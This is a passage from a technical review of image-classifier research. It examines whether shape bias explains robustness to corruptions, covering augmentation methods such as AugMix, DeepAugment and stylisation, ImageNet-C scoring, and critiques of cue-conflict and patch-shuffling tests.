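where $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, $\beta$ sets the starting threshold and $\lambda$ controls how quickly it falls. With $\beta = 0.0001$ and a sensitivity of zero, for example, the filter removes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power.

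Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The ordinary network had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. A version that developed quickly, at four months per pass, had a shape bias of 70% and a slightly higher accuracy of 65.0%. At two months per pass, shape bias was 83% and accuracy was 4.3 points below the ordinary network's. The slowest version, at one month per pass, had a shape bias of 90%, which is within the human range.

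The fast version seems to escape the trade-off, but Lu and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network trained without small crops. They avoided small crops in all their training because such crops often leave out the object's overall structure. The ordinary network therefore went without an augmentation that usually raises accuracy, and it is still unknown how the fast version would compare with a network trained on standard tight crops.

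Most of the effect came from contrast. Shape bias was 73% with the contrast schedule alone, compared with 41% with blur alone, 44% with blur and colour, and 85% with all three. Each figure comes from a single trained network. Lu and colleagues argue that strong, broad waves carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones mostly carry texture. Fine detail in photographs also tends to have little power, so the contrast filter probably removes much of what blur would remove.

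The order of the training images also mattered. In a control experiment, Lu and colleagues used the same degraded images but shuffled the simulated ages. The network trained in the natural order gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers than the one trained in shuffled order, especially in the middle and later parts of training. Its strong shape bias appeared early, at a simulated age of about 20 months, and lasted after the images became clear. The full schedule also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including two vision transformers, and in ResNet-50s trained with SimCLR and another self-supervised method.

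Lu and colleagues also used a test without style transfer. In its pictures, the parts of a scene, such as a forest or a city, form the shape of a cat, a guitar or another object. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of pictures, one trained on style-transferred images in 14.3%, and the slowest-developing network in 36.2%. The fast-developing network named it in only 16.4%, despite its much higher shape bias on cue-conflict images. A high shape bias on those images therefore doesn't guarantee that a network can recognise a shape whose parts are spread across a scene.

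Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, applied a similar idea to self-supervised training on video. They moved from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp images, and also trained the network to give similar outputs for neighbouring frames. In one set of experiments, they tested the effect of order using videos of single objects and a ResNet trained with SimCLR. The average error on corrupted images, relative to a reference network, was 84.8 with the colour schedule in its natural order, 87.3 when shuffled and 94.1 when reversed, compared with 90.8 for training on full colour throughout. Combining colour, blur and neighbouring frames reduced the error to 72.0.

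A longer version of the method used the infant-like schedule for the first 30% of training and ordinary augmentation after that. Cai and colleagues used it to train ResNets and vision transformers on video from a camera worn by a young child, and compared the results with standard training. With SimCLR, shape bias rose from 19.8% to 29.1% in a transformer and from 41.1% to 45.1% in a ResNet. With DINO, which trains a network to match the output of a "teacher" network, it rose from 19.3% to 24.0% in a ResNet and hardly at all in a transformer.

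These scores cover only three object classes, and their denominator, unlike the usual one, counts images that any of the compared networks classified by shape or texture, so they are not comparable with the figures from Lu and colleagues. On silhouettes, which contain no texture, the schedule raised the DINO transformer's accuracy from 51.1% to 62.2%, made no difference to the DINO ResNet's, and lowered the SimCLR ResNet's from 54.4% to 41.1%.

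## Training against noise, blur and weather corruptions

Training with colour distortion, blur and noise made a ResNet-50 more accurate on sketches and more likely to classify by shape. Many researchers have suspected that greater use of shape also explains how augmentation helps classifiers cope with corrupted photographs. Noise and blur tend to destroy a cat's fur before its outline, so a classifier that uses the outline should lose less accuracy. Augmentation certainly makes classifiers more robust to such corruptions, often by a wide margin, but the evidence that greater use of shape is the reason is much weaker.

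### How ImageNet-C scores a classifier

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) tests classifiers on ImageNet-C, whose 15 corruptions are meant to resemble damage to real pictures. Three kinds of pixel noise imitate poor light and electronic faults. Four kinds of blur imitate bad focus, frosted glass, camera motion and zooming. The weather corruptions are snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness, and the digital ones are altered contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and local stretching.

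Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the benchmark divides a classifier's error on each one by the error of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the classifier's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error is the average of $\mathrm{CE}_c$ over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. If a network mislabels 60% of foggy pictures across the five severities and AlexNet mislabels 80%, the network's corruption error for fog is 75%.

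A classifier can get a low score just by being accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also defined a relative version, which subtracts the error on clean images first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7 on the first measure and 105.0 on this one. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, but its accuracy drops slightly more than AlexNet's when pictures are corrupted. The choice of measure matters for the argument about shape.

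The benchmark's rules discourage training on the 15 corruptions themselves. Scores from different papers are hard to compare, because the same ordinary ResNet-50 can score 76.7 in one and 80.6 in another. Augmentation isn't the only way to improve, since ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, reached 62.2 without any aimed at corruptions.

### AugMix

In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) wanted to prepare a classifier for corruptions absent from its training. They started from simple operations such as rotating a picture, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels. They excluded any operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including changes of contrast and brightness.

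For each training photograph $x$, the procedure builds three chains. Each chain applies between one and three randomly chosen operations in a row. The procedure blends the three results using random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1, then blends that mixture with the original photograph in a random proportion $m$:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

With $m = 0.4$ and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the final picture is 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain. The method blends pictures because long chains soon make a photograph unrecognisable. Averaging several short chains with the original gives varied pictures that still look roughly like the photograph.

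AugMix also changes the loss. At each step the network classifies the original and two separately generated mixtures, which gives three lists of class probabilities, $p$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The loss is

$$L(p, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p;\,p_1;\,p_2)$$

where $\mathrm{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the three lists disagree, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. To compute it, one averages the lists to get $M$ and then averages their distances from $M$:

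$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p\,\Vert M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_1\Vert M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\Vert M]\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\,\Vert M] = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{M_k}$$

Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original photograph, 0.9 on one mixture and 0.6 on the other. The average is 0.8 and the divergence is about 0.06, whereas it would be zero if all three predictions were the same. Training uses the correct label $y$ only with the original photograph, and uses the mixtures to make the network's predictions consistent.

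AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. Error fell on all 15 corruptions, by between 7 points for brightness and 21 for contrast. The network's predictions also flipped less often on sequences of images that change slightly from frame to frame, with the flip rate falling from 57.2% to 37.4% of AlexNet's. Adding stylised images lowered the mean corruption error further, to 64.9, but raised the clean error to 25.2%.

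An experiment on corrupted CIFAR-10 images tested the parts of the method separately. A wide ResNet with standard training mislabelled 26.9% of the images. Using a single random chain per image cut this to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss cut it to 14.7%. Blending chains without the consistency loss gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Varied augmentation alone therefore accounts for most of the gain, but not every kind of variety helps. Averaged over four architectures, cutout and CutMix slightly lowered the error on clean images but raised it on corrupted ones, from 29.0% to just over 30%.

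### Noise training, DeepAugment, PixMix and recent scores

The obvious way to prepare a network for noise is to train it on noisy images. Patch Gaussian adds random noise to square patches of the training images, while ANT learns which noise is hardest for the classifier. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) compares these methods on ImageNet-C. An ordinary ResNet-50 mislabelled 58.1% of the images. The error rate was 49.3% with Patch Gaussian, 48.8% with ANT and 49.2% with AugMix. These rates are not divided by AlexNet's.

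DeepAugment alters a picture's representation inside a neural network rather than the pixels directly. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment had a mean corruption error of 60.4, which fell to 53.6 when AugMix was added. Pretraining on ten times as much data lowered the error only to 65.8. *PixMix* (2021) describes a method that blends training photographs with fractals and with feature visualisations, which are synthetic pictures made to show what a network responds to. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, later retested many published ResNet-50s on one system. PixMix raised accuracy on corrupted images from 41.1% to 53.0%, compared with 50.8% for AugMix and 54.4% for DeepAugment.

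More recent gains come partly from better networks and training recipes. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Suppress and Diversify* a mean corruption error of 66.5 for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe that includes stronger augmentation, and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base. The ConvNeXt score matches that of the older ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Scores are roughly comparable across the two papers, since an ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 77 in both.

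Yang and colleagues then lowered these scores to 61.5 and 50.7 by changing the network's early filters instead of its training images. Early in training, their method keeps the filters whose outputs change least between clean and corrupted copies of an image, and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or shuffled versions of those. Clean accuracy fell by about one point in both networks. The ResNet-50 score is still well above the 53.6 from 2020, so augmentation remains hard to beat on that architecture.

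### Gains depend on what the test looks like

Leaving the test corruptions out of training doesn't guarantee a fair test, because a different operation can produce a similar picture. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 without motion blur, then tested them on it. Networks trained with geometric changes did much better than the ordinary network, while colour changes didn't help. The training procedure overlaid several shifted copies of each picture, which looks a lot like blur.

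To measure this similarity, they described each alteration $t$ by the average shift it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, whose output for an image $x$ is $\hat f(x)$:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

They then drew 100,000 samples $a$ from an augmentation scheme and took the distance from the corruption's average shift to the nearest one:

$$d = \min_{a}\,\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

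The nearest sample matters more than the average one because networks learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost no training images contained it. Across 512 combinations of nine basic operations, error tended to be lower when the nearest sample was closer to the corruption, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

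This suggests that some gains on ImageNet-C may not carry over to other damage. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions, including checkerboards, sparkles and concentric waves, and kept the ten least like the originals. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 found the new set about as hard as the old one. Every augmented network did worse on the new set:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions |
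|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of operations) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Stylised and ordinary photographs | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian's gain shrank from 8.8 points on ImageNet-C to 1.1 on the new set, while AugMix's fell from 8.9 to 5.3. Broad methods probably transfer better because a wide range of alterations is more likely to include one similar to an unfamiliar corruption. Five other models whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation showed no consistent drop. One of them, a large ResNeXt pretrained on loosely labelled images, had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the new set. It beat the best augmented ResNet-50 on both, by a much larger margin on the new set.

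In the retest by Gavrikov and Keuper, PixMix reversed the pattern, improving accuracy by 11.9 points on ImageNet-C and by 19.8 points on the newer corruptions. The fractals PixMix uses may look more like the newer corruptions than like fog or blur, in which case similarity would explain this result as well.

### Fine detail and broad structure

Another explanation for these limits involves spatial frequency, the width of the waves that make up a picture. Pixel noise easily obscures the weak, narrow (high-frequency) waves that carry fine detail, whereas fog mainly changes the broad (low-frequency) ones.

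Hendrycks and colleagues added waves of a single frequency to the CIFAR-10 test images and measured the error each wave caused. A network trained normally was robust to low frequencies, but its error exceeded 80% at high ones. A network trained with AugMix was much more robust at middle and high frequencies and equally robust at low ones. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture, so a pattern from CIFAR-10 may not hold for ImageNet.

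On this account, noise training should help against high-frequency corruptions and do little against others. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a version of patch noise on ImageNet, and their results fit this prediction. Corruption error fell from 79 to 67 for Gaussian noise, but only from 79 to 77 for contrast, and it stayed at 75 for fog. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) is usually cited for the stronger claim that noise training can make a classifier worse on low-frequency corruptions such as fog.

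A network trained to be robust can become better at using both fine detail and coarse structure. Gavrikov and Keuper removed either the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, or the low frequencies from ImageNet photographs. The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 63% of its accuracy without the high frequencies and 1% without the low ones. The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, the most accurate of their networks on ImageNet-C, kept 84% without the high frequencies and 9% without the low ones.

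A network that favours shape can still depend on high frequencies. The ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images strongly favoured shape, but it kept just 56% of its accuracy without the high frequencies, less than the ordinary network did. Outlines are sharp edges, which contain both high and low frequencies.

### Edge maps against stylised photographs

Training on both stylised and ordinary photographs made a ResNet-50 more robust to corruption, which Geirhos and colleagues linked to shape bias. But stylisation makes shape more useful and the training pictures more varied, so either could be the cause. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues designed the experiments in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* to separate the two effects.

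They used 20 ImageNet classes and an 18-layer ResNet. They turned each photograph into an edge map, a black-and-white drawing of its contours, to encourage the use of shape without any painted styles. They also made stylised edge maps, and a 50–50 overlay of stylised edges and the original photograph. Each network except the ordinary one trained first on its altered images and then on a mix that included ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the results.

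The shape and texture columns count answers on 100 cue-conflict images. The shape bias is the usual ratio of the two counts:

| Special training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
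| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edges over photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary one but was slightly less robust. The overlay network was the most robust, though it gave fewer shape answers than any other specially trained network. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation works as a strong augmentation that keeps pictures close to real photographs, and that shape bias is a by-product.

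They also describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the stylised one. It did give more shape answers, but the stylised network has the higher ratio because it gave only two texture answers. Another test supports their description. When they cut photographs into a 4-by-4 grid and shuffled the pieces, the edge-map network classified 28.4% correctly and the stylised one 35.6%, so the edge-map network depended more on the overall arrangement. The overlay network is less shape-biased than the stylised one by either measure and no less robust.

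The main findings held for a ResNet-50. Training on edge maps lowered its accuracy on corrupted images from 58.0% to 52.2%, while training on stylised photographs raised it to 78.2%. With 200 classes, training on stylised photographs gave 52.4% accuracy. Training on edge maps and then on stylised photographs gave more shape answers, but accuracy was only 47.7%.

One objection is that edge maps teach a fragile kind of shape. Blur erases thin contours and noise adds false ones, so a network that depends on contours might fail on both for reasons that don't apply to shape in general. The experiment therefore shows that *some* ways of increasing the use of shape don't improve robustness, but it can't rule out that using shape features less easily disrupted by blur and noise would.

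Hermann and colleagues found that ordinary networks hold more shape information than they use, and the same seems to be true of features that survive corruption. Mummadi and colleagues froze the convolutional filters of an ordinary network and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift its feature maps. Retraining these on blurred pictures raised accuracy on blurred test images from 43.0% to 77.3%. Retraining them on stylised pictures raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. Since the filters hadn't changed, the network must already have been able to detect the useful features but given them little weight.

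### Thirty-nine augmentations

Edge maps and stylisation are unusual ways to train a classifier. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) trained a separate ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes for each of 39 augmentations, a wider range that included blur, noise, rain-like effects, hidden regions and changes of viewpoint. They then tested each network on 17 altered datasets. Twelve involve noise, blur and similar damage, and five involve changes of style, such as sketches and silhouettes.

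Networks with a higher shape bias tended to do better on the style tests and worse on the noise tests. If that is right, whether shape bias helps depends on which kind of robustness one wants. But the evidence is fairly thin. Golpayegani and colleagues show the trend only as fitted curves, without correlation coefficients. They also calculated shape bias from one of the five style tests, the cue-conflict set, so part of the positive trend comes from this overlap.

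Of the individual augmentations, darkening the pictures improved average robustness the most, followed by stretching them on a distorted grid. Grid distortion raised average accuracy on the altered datasets from 38.9% to 43.0% and clean accuracy from 89.1% to 94.9%, so improving robustness does not have to reduce clean accuracy. Wavy distortion lowered robustness by 3.5 points. The augmented training sets were twice as large as the baseline's, so some of the gains may come from the additional training.

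### One architecture, 48 ways of training

Earlier comparisons often mixed architectures, which can affect both shape bias and robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper avoided this by comparing 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. They prepared the test images identically for every network. This selection shows how poorly shape bias predicts accuracy on corrupted images:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Points lost |
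|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern recipe (torchvision V2) | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 30.3 |
| Ordinary | 21% | 76.1% | 41.1% | 35.0 |
| PixMix | 26% | 78.1% | 53.0% | 25.1 |
| AugMix | 30% | 77.5% | 50.8% | 26.8 |
| DeepAugment | 39% | 76.7% | 54.4% | 22.3 |
| Noise | 51% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 22.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 16.3 |
| Adversarial (strongest attack) | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% | 25.8 |
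| Stylised images only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 20.4 |

The modern recipe made the network more texture-biased than ordinary training did, yet it added 9 points of accuracy on corrupted images. Noise training and DeepAugment with AugMix produced almost the same shape bias, but the noise-trained network was 15 points less accurate on corrupted images. Across the collection, networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary test images. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated only with accuracy on sketches, renditions and stylised images, and only moderately.

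There are still two arguments in favour of shape bias. The first is that, among networks trained with ordinary augmentations, those with more shape bias tend to be more robust. For the 12 networks that Gavrikov and Keuper class as augmentation models, the rank correlation between shape bias and ImageNet-C accuracy is about 0.6. Their overall robustness score doesn't show this, partly because it also includes ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs on which only strongly texture-biased networks did noticeably better.

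The other argument is that accuracy on corrupted images may be the wrong measure. If robustness means how well accuracy holds up under corruption, the network trained only on stylised images is more robust than the ordinary network. Its clean accuracy is low, but corruption lowers its accuracy by 20.4 points, compared with 35.0 for the ordinary network. It keeps 66% of its clean accuracy, compared with 54% for the ordinary network.

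Neither argument shows that shape bias causes robustness. An augmentation that varies how pictures look makes texture less reliable and also gets the network used to unfamiliar appearances, so shape bias and robustness would rise together even if neither affected the other. The experiments with edge maps and overlays, which separate the two, support that explanation. Gavrikov and Keuper are more cautious, saying that their comparison can neither prove nor exclude a causal link, and that a bias too weak to explain robustness on its own might still help when combined with something else.

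Adversarial training is a useful last test because it shifts the cues a network uses so strongly. It is a form of augmentation that searches for the small change $\delta$ to each picture that most increases the loss, and trains on the result:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The limit $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the attack and is usually small enough that people barely notice the change. In one series of five networks from Gavrikov and Keuper, training against stronger attacks raised shape bias from 37% to 72% and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 40.1% to 28.8%. All five were practically unable to classify pictures that contained only high frequencies. The most shape-biased network lost fewer points to corruption than the ordinary network, but only because its clean accuracy was lower to begin with. It kept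 53% of its clean accuracy, while the ordinary network kept 54%.

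## Two later tests that dispute the texture finding

Nearly every shape-bias figure in the research described so far comes from cue-conflict images. Two papers argue that these images are a poor guide to the cues a classifier uses. Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and concluded that convolutional networks depend far more on local shape than on texture. Kim and colleagues showed networks each cue on its own, in a benchmark called REFINED-BIAS, and found that an ordinary ResNet-50 recognises shapes and textures about equally well. Both tests also have weaknesses, and neither paper compared training with and without random crops.

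### Objections to cue-conflict images

Burgert and colleagues argue that a classifier's choice between shape and texture in a cue-conflict image may only show which cue stands out more. As the toy model showed, a classifier can choose texture when the cues conflict and still rely on both equally. Evidence that a classifier prefers one cue therefore can't refute a finding about how much it relies on each.

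The paper also criticises the images. Style transfer carries over colours and pieces of outline as well as texture, so a boat with "chair texture" can contain recognisable bits of chair. It also spreads the texture over the background, so texture takes up more of the picture than shape does. A convolutional network averages its feature maps over the whole image, so this probably makes it rely more on texture. An early control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues fits this objection, since the networks' texture bias was weaker when the texture filled only a silhouette.

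The human results may be biased toward shape, because participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which might have drawn their attention to outlines. Burgert and colleagues did not repeat the conflict test without icons, so the size of any such bias is unknown.

Kim and colleagues tested how recognisable the two cues are by asking 22 people to name both the shape class and the texture class of cue-conflict images. People got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. They also agreed with one another much less about texture. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is at chance level, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Style transfer gives no control over how strongly each cue comes through. In one image, a keyboard has almost disappeared under elephant skin, so the answer "elephant" is weak evidence that a network favours texture over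 shape.

Another problem is that a "shape" answer seems to reflect contours and parts more than the overall outline. Across many pretrained networks, the classes whose shapes were easy to recognise in cue-conflict images tended to be the ones that were easy in edge drawings, but not the ones that were easy as silhouettes.

Finally, the usual scoring considers only the 16 broad classes. If a network's top three guesses are rabbit, cat and dog, and rabbit isn't on the list, the answer counts as "cat". When Kim and colleagues kept all the ImageNet classes, pretrained networks named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. Restricting the list raised these figures to 20% and 30%. The restriction therefore makes networks look better at shape than they are and hides some of their texture bias, while some of the test's other flaws exaggerate it.

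### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues took 800 ImageNet validation photographs, 50 in each of 16 broad classes, and made altered versions of each photograph. Each version weakens one cue and leaves the others mostly intact.

To disrupt shape, they used patch shuffling, which cuts a picture into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. A 3-by-3 grid, with squares about 75 pixels wide, breaks up the outline but leaves many parts whole, so they treated it as removing global shape. A 6-by-6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also cuts through eyes, wheels and handles, so they treated it as removing local shape. To disrupt colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale.

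To weaken texture they used a bilateral filter, which blurs a picture but tries to keep its edges. It replaces the colour $I(p)$ of each pixel with a weighted average over nearby pixels $q$:

$$I'(p) = \frac{1}{W_p}\sum_{q} e^{-\lVert p-q\rVert^2/2\sigma_s^2}\; e^{-\lVert I(p)-I(q)\rVert^2/2\sigma_c^2}\; I(q)$$

$W_p$ is the sum of the weights. The first exponential gives less weight to distant pixels, and the second to pixels of a different colour. With the paper's setting of $\sigma_c = 170$, a neighbour at a colour distance of 50 keeps 96% of its full weight, and one at a distance of 300 keeps 21%. The mild contrasts within a patch of fur therefore average out, while a sharp boundary between a dark animal and a bright wall mostly survives.

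Twenty people took part in the human comparison. Each saw every photograph once, in one of five versions (the original or one of the four altered ones), so four people saw each version of a photograph. The pictures appeared as briefly as in the study by Geirhos and colleagues, but participants chose from an alphabetical list of class names instead of icons. They could also answer "not clear".

The table gives the share of accuracy on the original photographs that each observer kept:

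| Observer | 3-by-3 shuffle (global shape) | 6-by-6 shuffle (local shape) | Bilateral filter (texture) | Greyscale (colour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, plain training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
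| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| Swin | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The first five networks are convolutional and the last four are vision transformers. The plain ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% after the finer shuffle. A network that just added up patches of texture would lose little accuracy from shuffling, because shuffling preserves nearly all the texture. The result is good evidence against the strong claim that networks like ResNet-50 ignore how the parts of a picture fit together. By this measure, the plain ResNet-50 depends on an intact layout much more than people do.

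The 37-pixel pieces also contain plenty of evidence of an image's class, since BagNets did well on ordinary photographs with patches of only 33 pixels. The plain ResNet-50 evidently could not use that evidence once the pieces were shuffled, either because it needed larger structures or because the shuffling itself misled it.

Two details of the method could affect the numbers. Most of the photographs were the ones that a pretrained ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so they were unusually easy. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the class a probability above 50%. Counting the most probable class instead raised the plain network's figure for the finer shuffle from 28% to 36%, but the ranking of the cues did not change.

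The pattern also held across the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, the plain ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy after texture smoothing and 24% after the 6-by-6 shuffle. The shuffle reduced accuracy more than smoothing did in 88% of classes. The exceptions included corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, which are recognisable from almost any piece. Smoothing reduced accuracy much more than it had with 16 broad classes, perhaps because texture helps to distinguish similar animals and objects.

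Reliance also differed between kinds of image. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design from scratch on five collections of aerial and satellite photographs. These networks lost much more accuracy from texture smoothing than networks trained on everyday photographs did, and less from shuffling. This would be expected if networks learn whatever cue predicts the label, because classes such as farmland and residential areas are repeating patterns. On medical images, results varied between datasets, but removing colour usually reduced accuracy substantially. Starting from ImageNet-trained weights made the aerial networks up to 20% less sensitive to the loss of texture or colour, so earlier training also affects reliance somewhat.

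### False edges and familiar distortions

Patch shuffling removes the layout of a picture, but it also adds straight edges where unrelated squares meet. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett had already argued in 2022 that such artefacts can spoil a test. If the false edges resemble something the network has learned, they lower its accuracy, and the tester wrongly attributes the drop to the missing layout.

They looked for this by checking which wrong answers became more common. For each training run $r$, let $c^r$ be the rise in the share of errors that name class $c$, and let $c^r_{\max}$ be the rise for the class that gains most across runs. Their data interference index is

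$$\mathrm{DI} = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\frac{c^r_{\max}}{\sum_c c^r}\;\mathbb{E}_{r'}\big[c^{r'}_{\max}\big]\right]$$

The index multiplies the fraction of new errors that go to that one class by the average size of the class's rise. Five ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 all tended to label shuffled pictures "truck", a class with strong horizontal and vertical edges. If shuffling only destroyed information, the extra errors might spread over many classes and the index would be low.

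The training method changed how much this happened. The index was 2.82 for ordinary networks and 2.40 for networks trained with MixUp, but 0.31 for CutMix and 0.59 for FMix, which mixes two images along irregular boundaries. CutMix and FMix put artificial edges into the training pictures, so the networks learn to give those edges little weight. MixUp blends whole pictures and adds no such edges.

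On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ordinary networks classified 13.5% of shuffled pictures correctly, compared with 42.3% for CutMix networks. But on cue-conflict images, the two kinds of network gave the shape answer about equally often (10.6% and 10.5%) and the texture answer at similar rates (26.0% and 23.7%). Marcu and Prügel-Bennett conclude that the shuffling test makes ordinary networks look more dependent on shape than they are.

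That inference is weaker than it looks because it treats the cue-conflict test as the correct measure. Cue-conflict images measure preference and shuffling measures reliance, so the results could disagree even if both tests were sound. However, the concentration of errors on "truck" doesn't depend on the cue-conflict images and is direct evidence that shuffling adds misleading information.

Occlusion tests, which cover part of a picture with a rectangle, have the same problem. Ordinary networks often misclassified partly covered pictures as one particular class, and changing the rectangle from plain black to a patterned patch changed the measured robustness. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a network trained on distortions does better on a distorted test because it relies less on the missing information or only because its training included similar damage.

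Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They list block-like artefacts among their method's limits and note that results for pretrained networks may reflect similarities between patch shuffling and augmentations such as cutout. Their texture check can't detect the artefacts. It compares local contrast and fine detail before and after the change and caps the score at 100%, so extra detail from false edges leaves the score unchanged.

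They did run a control experiment, in which they copied the lines between the shuffled squares, two pixels wide, onto the unshuffled photograph. This leaves almost all of the layout in place. The table shows the accuracy kept, first with the lines alone and then with full shuffling:

| Grid | ResNet-50, plain | ResNet-50, modern recipe | ConvNeXtV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 95% → 92% | 98% → 98% | 99% → 98% |
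| 4 by 4 | 81% → 55% | 87% → 84% | 96% → 86% |
| 8 by 8 | 54% → 7% | 55% → 34% | 91% → 35% |

The lines alone explain much of the loss, though not all of it, as Burgert and colleagues say. With the 8-by-8 grid, the plain ResNet-50 lost 46 points to the lines and 93 to shuffling. The modern ResNet-50 lost 45 and 66. The lines also cover some real detail, so not all of the loss comes from the false edges. Still, the 28% in the main experiment probably overstates how much the plain network relies on local shape. The control didn't include the 6-by-6 grid, so the size of the overstatement is hard to estimate.

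Marcu and Prügel-Bennett's criticism applies more strongly to the claim that modern training reduces reliance on local shape. The modern recipe trains for 600 passes with stronger augmentation, including CutMix. Burgert and colleagues' compiled training settings list four convolutional networks without CutMix, and these kept 22% to 42% of their accuracy after the 6-by-6 shuffle. The convolutional networks and ImageNet-trained transformers with CutMix kept 44% to 73%. Burgert and colleagues suggest that EfficientNet and MobileNet may have done poorly because of their architecture or limited capacity. The pattern would also be explained if training with CutMix made networks familiar with pasted rectangles.

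The control experiment gives some evidence against that explanation. The 8-by-8 lines reduced the accuracy of the modern and plain ResNet-50s by almost the same amount, so the modern network's advantage on shuffled pictures doesn't come from handling thin lines better. But CutMix trains a network on images with abrupt changes of content, which thin lines hardly imitate. A better test would be to train one architecture with and without CutMix, keeping everything else fixed.

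### Making the damage comparable

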